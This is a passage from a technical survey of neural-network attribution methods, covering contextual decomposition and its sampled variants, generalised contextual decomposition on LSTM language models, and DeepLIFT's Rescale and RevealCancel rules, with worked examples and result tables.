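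That result supports using the scores as a training signal, but it does not compare allocation rules. The choice of rule could matter here because, under the ReLU rule, a patch can score zero at a neuron and still lower the neuron's output below what the rest of the image would have produced alone, as the −3 did with the 5. A penalty on the patch's own score would not directly target that effect.

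### Should a group's score depend on its surroundings?

In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2019) object to both versions of contextual decomposition. They argue that if β measures what comes solely from a phrase, β should not change when the surrounding words change.

The argument starts from the way ACD and the negation test measure interactions, by subtracting separate scores. In game theory, the matching quantity compares what two players jointly add to a coalition with what each adds without the other. What one player adds without the other cannot depend on the absent player. So the subtraction measures an interaction in this sense only if the score of "interesting" in "not interesting" does not depend on "not".

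The half-share rule fails this requirement because half of the group's score comes from its effect when γ is present. The newer ReLU rule doesn't use γ, but the bias rule does, as Jin and colleagues point out, because the group's share of b depends on |Wγ|. In the earlier example, the group's part was 2.4, 2.1 or 3 depending only on the complement. In image networks, the complement can also affect the group's score through max-pooling, because it helps determine which position is selected.

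Always giving the bias to the complement would remove the dependence on the bias, but Singh and colleagues tried this and found that the heat maps were noisier.

Whether dependence on context is a fault depends on the question. It is fine for explaining why a network gave a particular review a low score. But a tree of phrases is supposed to show how a sentence's meaning builds up from its words, and for that it makes more sense to score each phrase before its neighbours affect it. The objection to context dependence is strongest against the claim that β contains only what comes from the group.

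### Averaging over other contexts

Jin and colleagues define a phrase's context-independent importance as the average change in the model's output when the phrase is removed, taken over many possible contexts. Their method, sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD), applies this idea at every activation function. It replaces the actual γ with an average over the values that γ might have taken:

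β′ = E[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)].

E is the expected value over contexts. Suppose a ReLU receives a group part of 2, and γ is equally likely to be −3, −1 or 1.

| Remaining part γ | Half-share score | ReLU(β) | ReLU(2 + γ) − ReLU(γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last column averages 1, and SCD gives the group this score whichever of the three contexts is the real one. If there is no bias, the ReLU rule also gives the same score in every context, in this case 2, and it needs no sampling.

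In each sampled context, SCD computes the difference σ(β + γ) − σ(γ), which gives the group the entire joint term (λ = 1), as leave-one-out does, instead of half of it. SCD then averages over contexts, so the score no longer depends on the group's actual surroundings.

The averaging can also move credit even when there is no joint term. If the real γ is 1, both parts are positive and the ReLU leaves them unchanged at 2 and 1. SCD gives the group a score of 1 and the complement 2, so the total is still 3. But the group gets credit for only half of its own effect, because it would have had less effect in other sentences.

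Jin and colleagues generate the contexts with a language model trained on the classifier's training texts. They remove up to N words on each side of the phrase, generate replacements with the model, and run every new sentence through the classifier. At each activation function, they record the total input h and average σ(h) − σ(h − β) over these sentences. Their experiments use N = 10 and sample 20 contexts for each phrase.

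A second method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), uses the same sampled sentences but leaves the network's layers unchanged. It replaces the phrase with padding, which stands for no word, and averages the change in the final score.

### Results on LSTMs and BERT

Jin and colleagues tested these methods on LSTMs and on BERT, a Transformer language model they adapted to each task. As in the original LSTM experiments, they correlated word scores with the coefficients of a linear model. They correlated phrase scores with the human ratings in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The table gives the correlations for that dataset.

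| Method | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 0.490 | 0.223 | 0.408 |
| Phrase fed in by itself | 0.680 | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.489 |
| GradSHAP | 0.702 | 0.540 | 0.507 | 0.599 |
| Contextual decomposition, half shares | 0.623 | 0.473 | 0.233 | 0.307 |
| ACD | 0.250 | 0.186 | 0.305 | 0.370 |
| SCD | 0.715 | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.602 |
| SOC | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.627 | 0.663 |

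SCD and SOC outperform both earlier forms of contextual decomposition in every column, by a wide margin on BERT. However, the evaluation measures favor them, because a word's coefficient is the same in every sentence and a score that varies with context is bound to lose some correlation with it.

Jin and colleagues partly address this by averaging each method's scores over the test sentences. Half-share contextual decomposition then rises to 0.696 for words in the LSTM, close to SCD's 0.735. On BERT it reaches only 0.364, compared with 0.560 for SCD. Dependence on context may explain much of the gap for words in the LSTM, but it doesn't explain most of the gap on BERT.

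Other comparisons support the same conclusion. GradSHAP, a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, nearly equals SCD on BERT phrases without sampling new contexts. In a separate test on relation extraction, where the model identifies how two people or organisations are connected, occlusion had a word correlation of 0.765 on BERT, even though its scores depend fully on context. SCD had 0.798 and half-share contextual decomposition had 0.005, so something other than context dependence must have caused the half-share method to fail when it was transferred to BERT.

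ACD's low scores on the LSTM probably reflect a mismatch between rule and network more than a problem with context, since ACD's activation rule doesn't use γ at all. An LSTM uses sigmoid and tanh, but in their 2021 chapter Singh and colleagues give the new rule only for ReLU and refer readers to the original LSTM paper for the other two. Applying β′ = σ(β) to a sigmoid would give even an empty group a score of sigmoid(0) = ½. According to the official code's PyPI page, *Hierarchical neural-net interpretations (ACD)*, the package handles the layers of common image networks, but other networks may need a custom function. These LSTM results are therefore poor evidence against the ReLU rule in the networks it was designed for.

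Feeding the phrase in by itself also did well on the LSTM and took almost no computation. To show how this method can fail, Jin and colleagues trained another LSTM on the usual sentences plus isolated words with reversed labels. It classified full sentences as accurately as before, but the method's word correlation fell to −0.38, while SCD and SOC both stayed above 0.60. A network's response to an isolated fragment can be very different from the role the fragment plays in a sentence. This is also a concern for the ReLU rule, which comes close to running the network on the group alone, although the experiment did not include ACD.

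### What the averaging costs

Sampling requires a trained language model and, at the settings used here, runs the classifier on 20 altered sentences for every phrase. The user also has to choose N. Correlations improved as N grew and then levelled off, which Jin and colleagues interpret as a sign that distant words rarely interact with the phrase. They add that the quality of the language model may limit further improvement.

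Words outside the N-word window stay in place, so in a long text the score still depends on them. The user can also choose to keep nearby words fixed. Jin and colleagues keep "not" fixed in "not very interesting", and "very interesting" then gets a negative score because removing it makes the sentence less negative.

The score now depends on the probabilities the language model assigns to different contexts. In the example with a group part of 2, suppose γ is −3 with probability 0.25, −1 with probability 0.25 and 1 with probability 0.5. The group's score becomes 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 instead of 1. A different collection of reviews, or a better language model trained on the same reviews, could produce that change even though the classifier, the phrase and the sentence stay the same.

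## Generalised contextual decomposition: choosing which gate products count for the group

SCD changes the rule at activation functions, but in an LSTM the rule at the gates can matter more. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) introduced generalised contextual decomposition (GCD), which works much like the original method except that the user first lists which gate products count toward β.

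They applied it to a language model, which predicts the next word of a text. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary, so a phrase has one β for "greet" and another for "greets".

### Fifteen products and three ways to sort them

GCD adds the current word to the group or the complement before it divides an activation. Each gate then has contributions from the group, the complement and the bias. The old cell state has two parts, so multiplying it by the forget gate gives 3 × 2 = 6 products. The candidate has three parts, so multiplying it by the input gate gives 9 more. Of these 15 products, the original rule credits the group with the 5 that multiply a group term by another group term or by a bias term.

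Jumelet and colleagues report results for three other lists, which they call interaction sets. They call biases "intercepts", hence the names.

| Set | Products that count toward β | Question |
|---|---|---|
| IN | The original 5, products of a group source and a complement gate, and bias × bias at words inside the phrase | How much does this phrase contribute? |
| INTERCEPT* | The same kinds of product, with bias × bias at every word, every word in the complement, and the LSTM's starting state in the group | What would the biases and the starting state predict, given how this sentence sets the gates? |
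| no-INTERCEPT | Group × group, and products of a group source and a complement gate | How much does the phrase contribute without any product that involves a bias? |

The sets can give very different scores for the same content. In the earlier example of a forget gate at 0.9, IN credits the phrase with the full 73% that the LSTM still holds after three words, while the original rule credited it with 12.5%. No-INTERCEPT credits it with only 6.4%, because it drops the part of the gate that comes from the bias. No-INTERCEPT therefore removes both the constant content that the biases add and the phrase content that survives only because a bias helps to hold the gate open.

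### Why the source gets the credit

The main change in IN is that the group gets credit for products in which it supplies the source and the complement supplies the gate. Jumelet and colleagues argue for this from verb agreement. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject "boys" fixes the form of the verb, but the words in between determine when the network should use that information. If every product involving those words goes to the complement, the subject loses credit for information it supplied. They concede that giving the subject the whole product isn't quite right either. The idea comes from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for LSTMs that passes no credit to gates.

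In example B, this rule gives the group 0.70 and the complement −0.35. Each side keeps its score if the two swap roles, so separately computed scores add up to the output of 0.35. That is convenient, but the subtraction in the negation test would now give zero instead of the joint term.

The rule also lets later words erase a phrase's score. If they lower the forget gate to 0.1, β now keeps only 10% of its content at each word, as the LSTM does. This is suitable for measuring what reached the prediction, but less suitable for the "my favorite" test, where a phrase should keep its own sentiment.

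The printed equations' treatment of the output gate fits poorly with the argument about timing, because that gate helps control when stored information reaches the prediction. The equations split the gate, which *Beyond Word Importance* left whole, and credit the group only with the gate parts that come from the group or the bias. The definition of IN covers only the cell state, so it is unclear whether the experiments also applied the new rule at the output gate.

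### Should the bias always come first?

Jumelet and colleagues use all orders, not just the bias-first orders of the original method, because a bias that comes first gets the same contribution however large the other inputs are. Suppose a tanh receives a bias of 1 and an input of 3. With the bias first, the bias gets 0.762 and the input gets 0.238. Averaging over both orders gives the bias 0.383 and the input 0.616.

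They also say that always putting biases first gives them a larger contribution. That is true when the bias and the input have the same sign, but it can be false when their signs differ. With a bias of 1 and an input of −0.5, the bias gets 0.762 if it comes first and 0.843 when averaged over both orders. In their data, however, putting the bias first generally lowered the words' contributions.

There is a reasonable case for the older choice of starting from the bias, because the bias is present whatever the input is. Starting from it measures what the words add to what the neuron would do anyway. Averaging over all orders treats the bias as another contributor that could have been absent. Both versions are complete, and neither paper includes a test that would favour one over the other.

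Jumelet and colleagues noticed how much the order mattered only after peer review. They recomputed their results with all orders and moved the bias-first figures to a supplement, so readers can check the findings under both.

### Singular verbs as a default

Their main experiments used a two-layer English LSTM, with 650 units per layer, that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. A second language model gave similar results. The test sentences, from Yair Lakretz and colleagues, often put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The boys near the car greet". The full model passes if it scores the correct verb form higher than the incorrect one.

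GCD allows a second version of the test, which compares only the β scores of the two forms. If the model relies on the subject alone, removing everything else should not lower accuracy and might raise it. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Every column uses all orders except the last column, which puts the bias first.

| Subject, other noun | Full model | Subject, IN | INTERCEPT* | Subject, no-INTERCEPT | Subject, no-INTERCEPT, bias first |
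|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, none | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 | 7.7 |
| Plural, none | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 | 65.7 |
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 | 14.3 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 82.7 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 | 81.0 |

Under IN, plural subjects predict plural verbs perfectly, even where the full model makes mistakes. Singular subjects predict singular verbs less accurately, and the biases alone favour the singular in almost every sentence. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that singular is the model's default, partly encoded in its biases, and that a plural prediction needs evidence from the subject. Their plots of average contributions support this conclusion, since the contributions to plural verbs come mainly from plural nouns, while singular verbs also receive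 large contributions from words with no grammatical number.

The INTERCEPT* result is the most robust one here. When the sentence contains another noun, that set yields the singular at least 93% of the time, regardless of the bias order.

The no-INTERCEPT result is much less stable. The paper describes a strong preference for plural verbs once the products with biases are removed. That fits the bias-first figures, where a singular subject followed by a singular noun gets the right verb only 14.8% of the time. With all orders the figure is 72.7%, so the subject's score usually favours the singular. This conclusion therefore seems to reverse, although Jumelet and colleagues say that the change of order left their conclusions qualitatively intact.

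Another bias complicates the comparison. The decoder, the final layer that turns the hidden state into word scores, has its own constant for each word, and on average it favours plural verbs. Without it, the 72.7% rises to 88.7%. IN's score for the same sentences rises from 93.0% to 99.7%, slightly above the full model, so their lower accuracy is weak evidence that the model looks beyond a singular subject. (The supplement does not say whether the bias-first figures include the decoder's constant.)

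The singular default is also odd because the plural forms of the tested verbs were more than five times as common in the training data. *Language acquisition* (2023), which follows language models through training, found that they favoured plural verbs at the start. Perhaps the decoder learns the frequencies and the LSTM's biases partly offset them, in which case "default" describes one component better than the whole model.

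### A check that needs no allocation rule

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, intervened on the same LSTM with the same kind of sentences. In one test they replaced the candidate values at the subject and the other noun, in both layers, with averages over all sentences. This blocks the main route by which the nouns' number reaches the verb. The model then chose the singular in 61% to 66% of sentences, depending on the condition.

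That supports a lean toward the singular, but a much weaker one than the 93% or more from INTERCEPT*. The two tests differ, since Lu and colleagues leave other routes open and keep the decoder's constant term. Still, a score built from bias products need not match what the network does when it lacks the nouns' information. Lu and colleagues suggest that plural is the default signal, because plural verb forms are more frequent and a plural subject's influence is less concentrated on its main route, but their own intervention favours the singular.

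*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) applied relevance propagation to this LSTM and found that "the" often scores about as high as the nouns, though it isn't marked for grammatical number. GCD also finds strong contributions from such words, but Hao's result doesn't independently support the gate rule, because both methods assign no relevance to gates.

None of these results tests the new gate rule, because all three interaction sets credit the group when it is the source and the complement is the gate. Jumelet and colleagues also publish no comparison with the original five products. The argument about the subject and the intervening words may well be right, but it is based on how agreement works in English rather than on a measured improvement.

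### He and she

The second experiment tested which earlier person the model uses when it predicts "he" or "she". In "The monk liked the nun, because", either pronoun could come next, so predictions can't be scored as right or wrong. Jumelet and colleagues built 500 sentences for each combination of male or female subject and male or female object. One set used words with an unambiguous gender, such as "king" and "bride", and the other used jobs with a gender stereotype, such as "doctor" and "nurse".

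The table shows how often "he" scored higher than "she" in the unambiguous set. Figures in brackets leave out the decoder's constants.

| Subject, object | Full model | Subject alone | Object alone | INTERCEPT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100 | 100 (93.2) | 100 (97.8) | 100 (93.2) |
| Male, female | 58.6 | 100 (86.4) | 47.2 (0.8) | 100 (96.0) |
| Female, male | 37.0 | 29.2 (0.6) | 100 (97.2) | 100 (98.0) |
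| Female, female | 1.2 | 77.2 (0.8) | 88.8 (1.2) | 100 (92.2) |

In the last row, the full model almost always scores "she" higher than "he", but the subject's and object's separate scores are both usually higher for "he". This happens because the decoder adds a constant of 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", a gap that by itself would make "he" about five times as probable. In the separate scores, each woman's contribution has to overcome the whole gap alone, whereas in the full model the two contributions overcome it together. Without the constants, a female phrase's score is higher for "she" about 99% of the time.

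So both the decoder and the LSTM's own biases contain the masculine default, and female words carry a clear signal against it. Bias order matters less for the direction of this result, but it still changes the percentages. With the bias first, the female subject's score in the last row favours "he" in 50.0% of sentences instead of 77.2%.

Even when both people in a sentence have stereotypically female jobs, the full model prefers "he" in 84.6% of sentences. Without the decoder's constants, the subject's score favours "he" in 75.6% of them. The model treats "doctor" as male but does not reliably treat "nurse" as female. This default matches the training data, where "he" was nearly four times as common as "she". For verbs, however, the default was the rarer form, so frequency alone does not determine the default.

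### Extending the method to attention

The first GCD equations applied only to LSTMs. Jumelet (2020) released *diagNNose*, a library that tracks contributions through each operation of a network, whatever its design. According to its *attribute* documentation, the user can also choose which part receives a function's value at zero, such as the sigmoid's ½. By default, this value goes to the first part in the list.

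In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Wong and colleagues (2021) used this library to compare a plain LSTM with the SHA-RNN, which combines LSTM layers with a single attention layer. They trained both designs on English and on Dutch Wikipedia text. Attention computes a weighted average over earlier positions, and a softmax sets the weights so that they sum to 1.

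They needed rules for two new operations. For the softmax, the rule is

β′ = softmax(β)

γ′ = softmax(β + γ) − softmax(β).

For layer normalisation (LN), which subtracts the mean of a layer's values, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and constant δ, it is

β′ = LN(β) − δ

γ′ = LN(β + γ) − LN(β) + δ.

Both rules resemble the ReLU rule in image networks and keep γ out of the group's score, but softmax and layer normalisation don't behave like a ReLU when the group's part is small. If β is 0 at each of three positions, softmax(β) is ⅓ at each, so a group with no effect on the attention scores receives weights that sum to 1, while the complement's weights sum to 0. Layer normalisation rescales its input, so with a scale of 1 and no constant, a group part of (0.01, −0.01) becomes (1, −1). If the remaining part is (−2, 2), the layer's actual output is (−1, 1),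 so a negligible group gets a score as large as the whole output, with the opposite sign.

Kersten and colleagues then tested whether the subject contributes more to the correct verb form than to the incorrect one. Chance is 50%. These are the English results, in percentages, for sentences with another noun before the verb:

| Subject, other noun | LSTM: correct verb | LSTM: correct subject score | SHA-RNN: correct verb | SHA-RNN: correct subject score |
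|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 78.3 | 95.5 | 86.0 | 92.3 |
| Singular, plural | 54.8 | 94.0 | 83.8 | 93.5 |
| Plural, singular | 93.3 | 54.6 | 82.5 | 8.8 |
| Plural, plural | 96.8 | 59.5 | 97.0 | 9.0 |

In the English SHA-RNN, "boys" contributes more to "greets" than to "greet" in about nine sentences out of ten, although the model usually predicts "greet". The pattern is weaker in the Dutch SHA-RNN, where plural subjects contribute more to the correct verb form in about 21% of sentences. In the Dutch LSTM, the figure is about 70% for plural subjects but only 48% to 56% for singular ones.

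Kersten and colleagues compare this with the singular default reported in 2019, but note that their models' accuracy shows no matching bias. The English LSTM even shows the opposite pattern, doing worst on singular subjects followed by plural nouns. Under IN, the earlier LSTM also scored near-perfectly on plural subjects, while this one is close to chance.

Kersten and colleagues do not determine the cause. The SHA-RNN may rely on something other than the subject, but the softmax and layer-normalisation rules could also produce misleading scores in a model that handles agreement well. The study does not use a second attribution method to distinguish these explanations, and they propose comparing their results with those from integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values.

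## DeepLIFT: sharing in proportion, or separating positive from negative contributions

Contextual decomposition follows one group forward through the network, so each group needs its own pass. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) works backward from the output and scores every input feature in a single pass. A group's score is the sum of its features' scores, so the scores of separate groups always add up to the total, which wasn't true of the ReLU(β) rule in image networks.

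*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives DeepLIFT two alternative rules for activation functions. The Rescale rule divides a neuron's output in proportion to the contributions it receives. The RevealCancel rule first separates the positive contributions from the negative ones.

### Differences and multipliers

DeepLIFT explains the difference between a network's output on an input and its output on a reference input, the paper's name for the baseline. Running the network on both inputs gives each neuron a difference Δ, its actual activation minus its reference activation. The contributions to a neuron must add up to its Δ, so completeness holds at every neuron, not just at the output.

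The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels out of Δ and never receives credit. DeepLIFT therefore needs no rule for dividing the bias, whereas the versions of contextual decomposition divide it in several ways. In DeepLIFT, the starting value s in the general formula for the joint term is the activation function's input in the reference run.

The method carries credit backward with multipliers. The multiplier from x to t is x's contribution to t divided by Δx. It resembles a derivative, but it measures the change over the whole distance from the reference. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is simply the weight. Multipliers follow a chain rule:

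m(x→z) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→z),

where the yⱼ are the neurons between x and z.

Suppose both inputs to the network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) have a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. The ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = ½. The weights before and after it are both −1. The chain rule gives (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½, so each input contributes ½, and the two contributions add up to the rise in y from 0 to 1.

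Shrikumar and colleagues use an example of this kind to show what gradients miss. At this point the gradient is 0 for both inputs because the ReLU is inactive. Leave-one-out also gives both inputs an attribution of 0, because either one alone keeps y at 1.

### The Rescale rule

An activation function has only one input, the total of everything that reaches it. Completeness therefore fixes its multiplier at Δy/Δx. Rescale applies this one multiplier to every part of the total:

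β′ = β · [σ(s + β + γ) − σ(s)] / (β + γ)

γ′ = γ · [σ(s + β + γ) − σ(s)] / (β + γ).

Each part's contribution is its share of the input difference, multiplied by the output difference. These shares keep their signs, whereas the proportional policy in the earlier table used absolute sizes and divided only the joint term. If β + γ is close to zero, the rule uses the ordinary gradient instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

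In example A, the parts are 2 and −3, and the output stays at its reference value of 0. The multiplier is 0/(−1) = 0, so both sides score 0.

With zero bias and a zero reference, Rescale passes every part back unchanged through an active ReLU and passes back nothing through an inactive one. When the two parts have opposite signs, this gives the whole joint term to the part that is smaller in size. In example A, that part is the group's 2, and the joint term cancels its entire separate effect. If the group's part were 3 and the complement's were −2, the output would be 1 and the scores would be 3 and −2. The complement's −2 would have no effect alone, so its score would consist entirely of the joint term.

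Completeness can also make scores hard to compare across inputs. Suppose the final output is sigmoid(x₁ + x₂) with a reference of 0 for both inputs. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the output rises from ½ to almost 1 and x₁ scores 0.5. If both are 100, the output is again almost 1 and each scores 0.25, so x₁'s score halves even though x₁ has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend scoring contributions to the value that enters the final sigmoid or softmax, rather than to the probability that comes out.

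### A jump in the shares

Keep the group part of a zero-bias ReLU at 2 and move the remaining part slightly, from −1.99 to −2.01:

| Remaining part γ | Output | Rescale: group, complement | Half shares: group, complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.99 | 0.01 | 2, −1.99 | 1.005, −0.995 |
| −2.01 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

The output changes by 0.01, but the group's Rescale score drops from 2 to 0. The complement has become the larger of the two parts, so the joint term of about −2 is now assigned to the group instead of the complement. Half shares don't jump because each side always gets half of the joint term, which changes smoothly.

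Shrikumar and colleagues present continuity as an advantage of DeepLIFT, using the example of a ReLU with a single input and a bias of −10. As the input passes 10, gradient times input suddenly assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the bias, while DeepLIFT's score for the input rises gradually from 0. They are right about that neuron, but when there are two opposing contributions, only the sum of the scores has to be continuous.

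The jump occurs because the reference puts the ReLU exactly at its corner. If the starting value s is 0.1 instead of 0, the scores at γ = −2.01 are still 2 and −2.01, and at γ = −2.2 they are 1 and −1.1. The group's score still halves over a small change in γ, but continuously. Tanh and sigmoid have no corner, so Rescale's scores never jump at a single tanh or sigmoid neuron.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that DeepLIFT meets three of the paper's reliability axioms for whole networks under a similar condition, that the input is away from the boundaries where units switch on or off. Between those boundaries, a ReLU network's output and its DeepLIFT scores are both linear functions of the input.

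### The RevealCancel rule

RevealCancel adds up all the positive contributions to a neuron, Δx⁺, and all the negative ones, Δx⁻. It then averages the effect of each total over the two orders in which they can arrive:

Δy⁺ = ½[σ(s + Δx⁺) − σ(s)] + ½[σ(s + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − σ(s + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[σ(s + Δx⁻) − σ(s)] + ½[σ(s + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − σ(s + Δx⁺)].

This is the half-share formula from contextual decomposition, but it divides the output between positive and negative contributions, regardless of which features they come from, instead of between the user's group and the rest of the input. Each contribution then gets part of the positive or negative share, in proportion to its size.

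In example A, separating positive from negative contributions also separates the group from the complement, because the group supplies the only positive contribution and the complement the only negative one. RevealCancel assigns 1 to the group and −1 to the complement, as contextual decomposition does.

Now suppose the group's 2 is the sum of two terms, +4 and −2, and the complement still contributes −3. The totals are Δx⁺ = 4 and Δx⁻ = −5.

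1. The positive total would raise the output by 4 if it came first and by 0 if it came second, so Δy⁺ = 2.
2. The negative total would change the output by 0 if it came first and by −4 if it came second, so Δy⁻ = −2.
3. The multipliers are 2/4 = 0.5 for positive terms and (−2)/(−5) = 0.4 for negative ones.
4. The group gets 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the complement gets −3 × 0.4 = −1.2.

Contextual decomposition adds up the group's terms first and would still give 1 and −1. If the group's terms were +10 and −8, which also add up to 2, RevealCancel would give the group about 1.36. RevealCancel's score therefore depends on how much the terms cancel inside the group, even when the group's total effect on the neuron is the same. But the multipliers don't depend on which features are grouped, so one pass is enough for every possible group.

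If all the contributions have the same sign, one of the two totals is zero, and RevealCancel reduces to Rescale. For a tanh with contributions of 3 and 1, both rules give 0.749 and 0.250, while giving each feature half of the interaction would produce 0.616 and 0.383. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) accordingly finds that the two rules differ mainly in how they handle the joint effects of positive and negative features.

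In a deeper network, each neuron's difference has a positive and a negative part. At the next weighted sum, the method assigns both parts to the side that matches the sign of the neuron's net contribution, so positive and negative credit mix from layer to layer. If a neuron's net difference changes sign, both parts switch to the other side's multiplier. RevealCancel's scores can therefore jump too, although they don't at a single neuron.

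The mixing also has a benefit. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) studies backward methods whose heat maps converge, meaning that they become almost independent of the network's later layers. It identifies the mixing as what prevents this in DeepLIFT. The heat maps of an altered version without the mixing did converge.

### The minimum of two inputs

Shrikumar and colleagues motivate RevealCancel with the function min(x₁, x₂), which a network can build from one ReLU:

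min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Let x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, with a reference of 0 for both. The output is 3. If either input were 0, the output would be 0, so the whole 3 is a joint term.

The ReLU receives 5 and −3 and outputs 2. Under Rescale, its multiplier is 1, so it passes back 5 and −3. The final subtraction leaves x₁ with 5 − 5 = 0 and x₂ with 3. Under RevealCancel, the ReLU's positive contribution is ½(5) + ½(2) = 3.5 and its negative contribution is ½(0) + ½(2 − 5) = −1.5. The subtraction then leaves x₁ with 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and x₂ with 1.5.

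Rescale always credits the smaller input alone. If x₁ falls from 3.01 to 2.99 while x₂ stays at 3, almost the whole score moves from x₂ to x₁. Gradient times input and integrated gradients also credit only the smaller input.

RevealCancel's equal split better suits DeepLIFT's purpose of explaining the difference from the reference, because x₂ could not have raised the output from 0 without x₁. Rescale's answer can still be defended, since a small change in x₁ at (5, 3) doesn't change the output. Deng and colleagues find that Rescale satisfies all three of their principles for fair allocation. These principles require the joint term to be allocated to the inputs involved in it, but allow all of it to go to one of them.

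### The 2017 experiments

The first experiment used a network that classified MNIST handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. Shrikumar and colleagues tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. They ranked the pixels by how much more each contributed to the original digit than to the target, and erased up to 157 of them, or 20% of the image. They measured how far the log-odds moved toward the target on 1,000 test images.

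RevealCancel produced larger changes than the other backward methods, and using Rescale in some layers made the results worse. The paper plots the changes without stating averages, so it is hard to say exactly how large the advantage was. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and Shrikumar and colleagues took this as a sign that inactive or saturated neurons caused few problems on these images. RevealCancel's advantage therefore probably came from how it handles opposing contributions.

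The second experiment used artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters, with up to three inserted copies of each of two motifs, the short patterns to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. One network learned three tasks: detecting GATA1, TAL1, and both together.

The "both" task is much like the minimum function, since neither motif is enough alone. In sequences that contained both motifs, Rescale, integrated gradients and gradient times input sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less for this task, while RevealCancel never did.

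However, RevealCancel was noisier when they used it in every layer, and the best results came from using it only in the final fully connected layer, with Rescale in the two convolutional layers. Their explanation is that a convolutional neuron acts as a motif detector, and if it doesn't fire, its inputs may be noise that should get no credit. In example A, Rescale blocks the credit at the inactive neuron, while RevealCancel passes back 1 and −1. Which rule is better depends on whether the cancelled contributions are meaningful, which can differ between layers of the same network.

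### Which rule current software uses

Most current software implements only Rescale. Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, is one example, though its *DeepLift* documentation lists RevealCancel as planned for later releases. PyHealth, a library for medical models, also uses the Rescale multiplier, as does the DNA toolkit tangermeme (*Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*). The R package innsight offers both rules (*DeepLift*).

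The original code also has both rules, and its default for genomics is the mixture that worked best in 2017. The README for kundajelab's *DeepLIFT* explains that other packages replace the gradients in ordinary backpropagation, and that RevealCancel is hard to add that way. RevealCancel needs separate multipliers for the positive and negative parts, but backpropagation carries only one number back through each neuron. The README also says that DeepSHAP, a related method that averages over several references, does not support RevealCancel.

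Captum's rules for operations with two inputs can give the same function different attributions, depending on how someone wrote the code. If a programmer writes the minimum as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Captum applies Rescale and gives the inputs 0 and 3 in the example above. For a built-in minimum operation, it splits the joint term equally and gives them 1.5 and 1.5.

Captum uses the same equal split when it multiplies two signals, a case that neither of DeepLIFT's original rules covers. In example B, with zero as the reference for both factors, the gate and the source each get 0.175. Dividing each amount in proportion to its parts gives the group 0.425 and the complement −0.075, the same as the half-share policy.

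Recent evaluations usually test DeepLIFT as a single method and don't compare its two rules. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, applied it and four other methods to three large DNA models that predict where proteins bind. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were the pair that agreed most on the 20 most important positions, sharing roughly 13 on average. Their average overlap was 0.494, measured as the number of shared positions divided by the number that at least one of the two methods selected.

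Rescale and integrated gradients should agree to some extent, because they give identical scores at a single neuron if the path from the reference is a straight line. Sarpong and Commey note that the two also give identical scores in larger networks under restricted conditions, and recommend treating them as different methods otherwise. The README cites independent researchers who found a very high correlation between the two. In the DNA study, however, the rank correlation over all positions was below 0.4 for every pair of methods.

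Zhou and colleagues also masked the highest-scoring positions one after another. In one model, masking by DeepLIFT's ranking lowered the prediction for sequences that bind the protein CTCF more slowly than masking by the rankings from integrated gradients and from two methods that alter the input directly. For image classifiers, *H-Sets* (2026) finds that DeepLIFT sometimes produces competitively sparse scores but isn't consistently faithful to the model.

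DeepLIFT's reference input is easier to change than its Rescale rule. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) keeps Rescale but replaces the all-zero reference with an observed example, because a row of zeros may not describe any real network traffic.

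## Layer-wise relevance propagation: passing the output's score back through activations and gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backward from the output, but unlike DeepLIFT it runs the network only once and needs no reference input. It passes the output's value back, layer by layer, until every input feature has a share of it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers.

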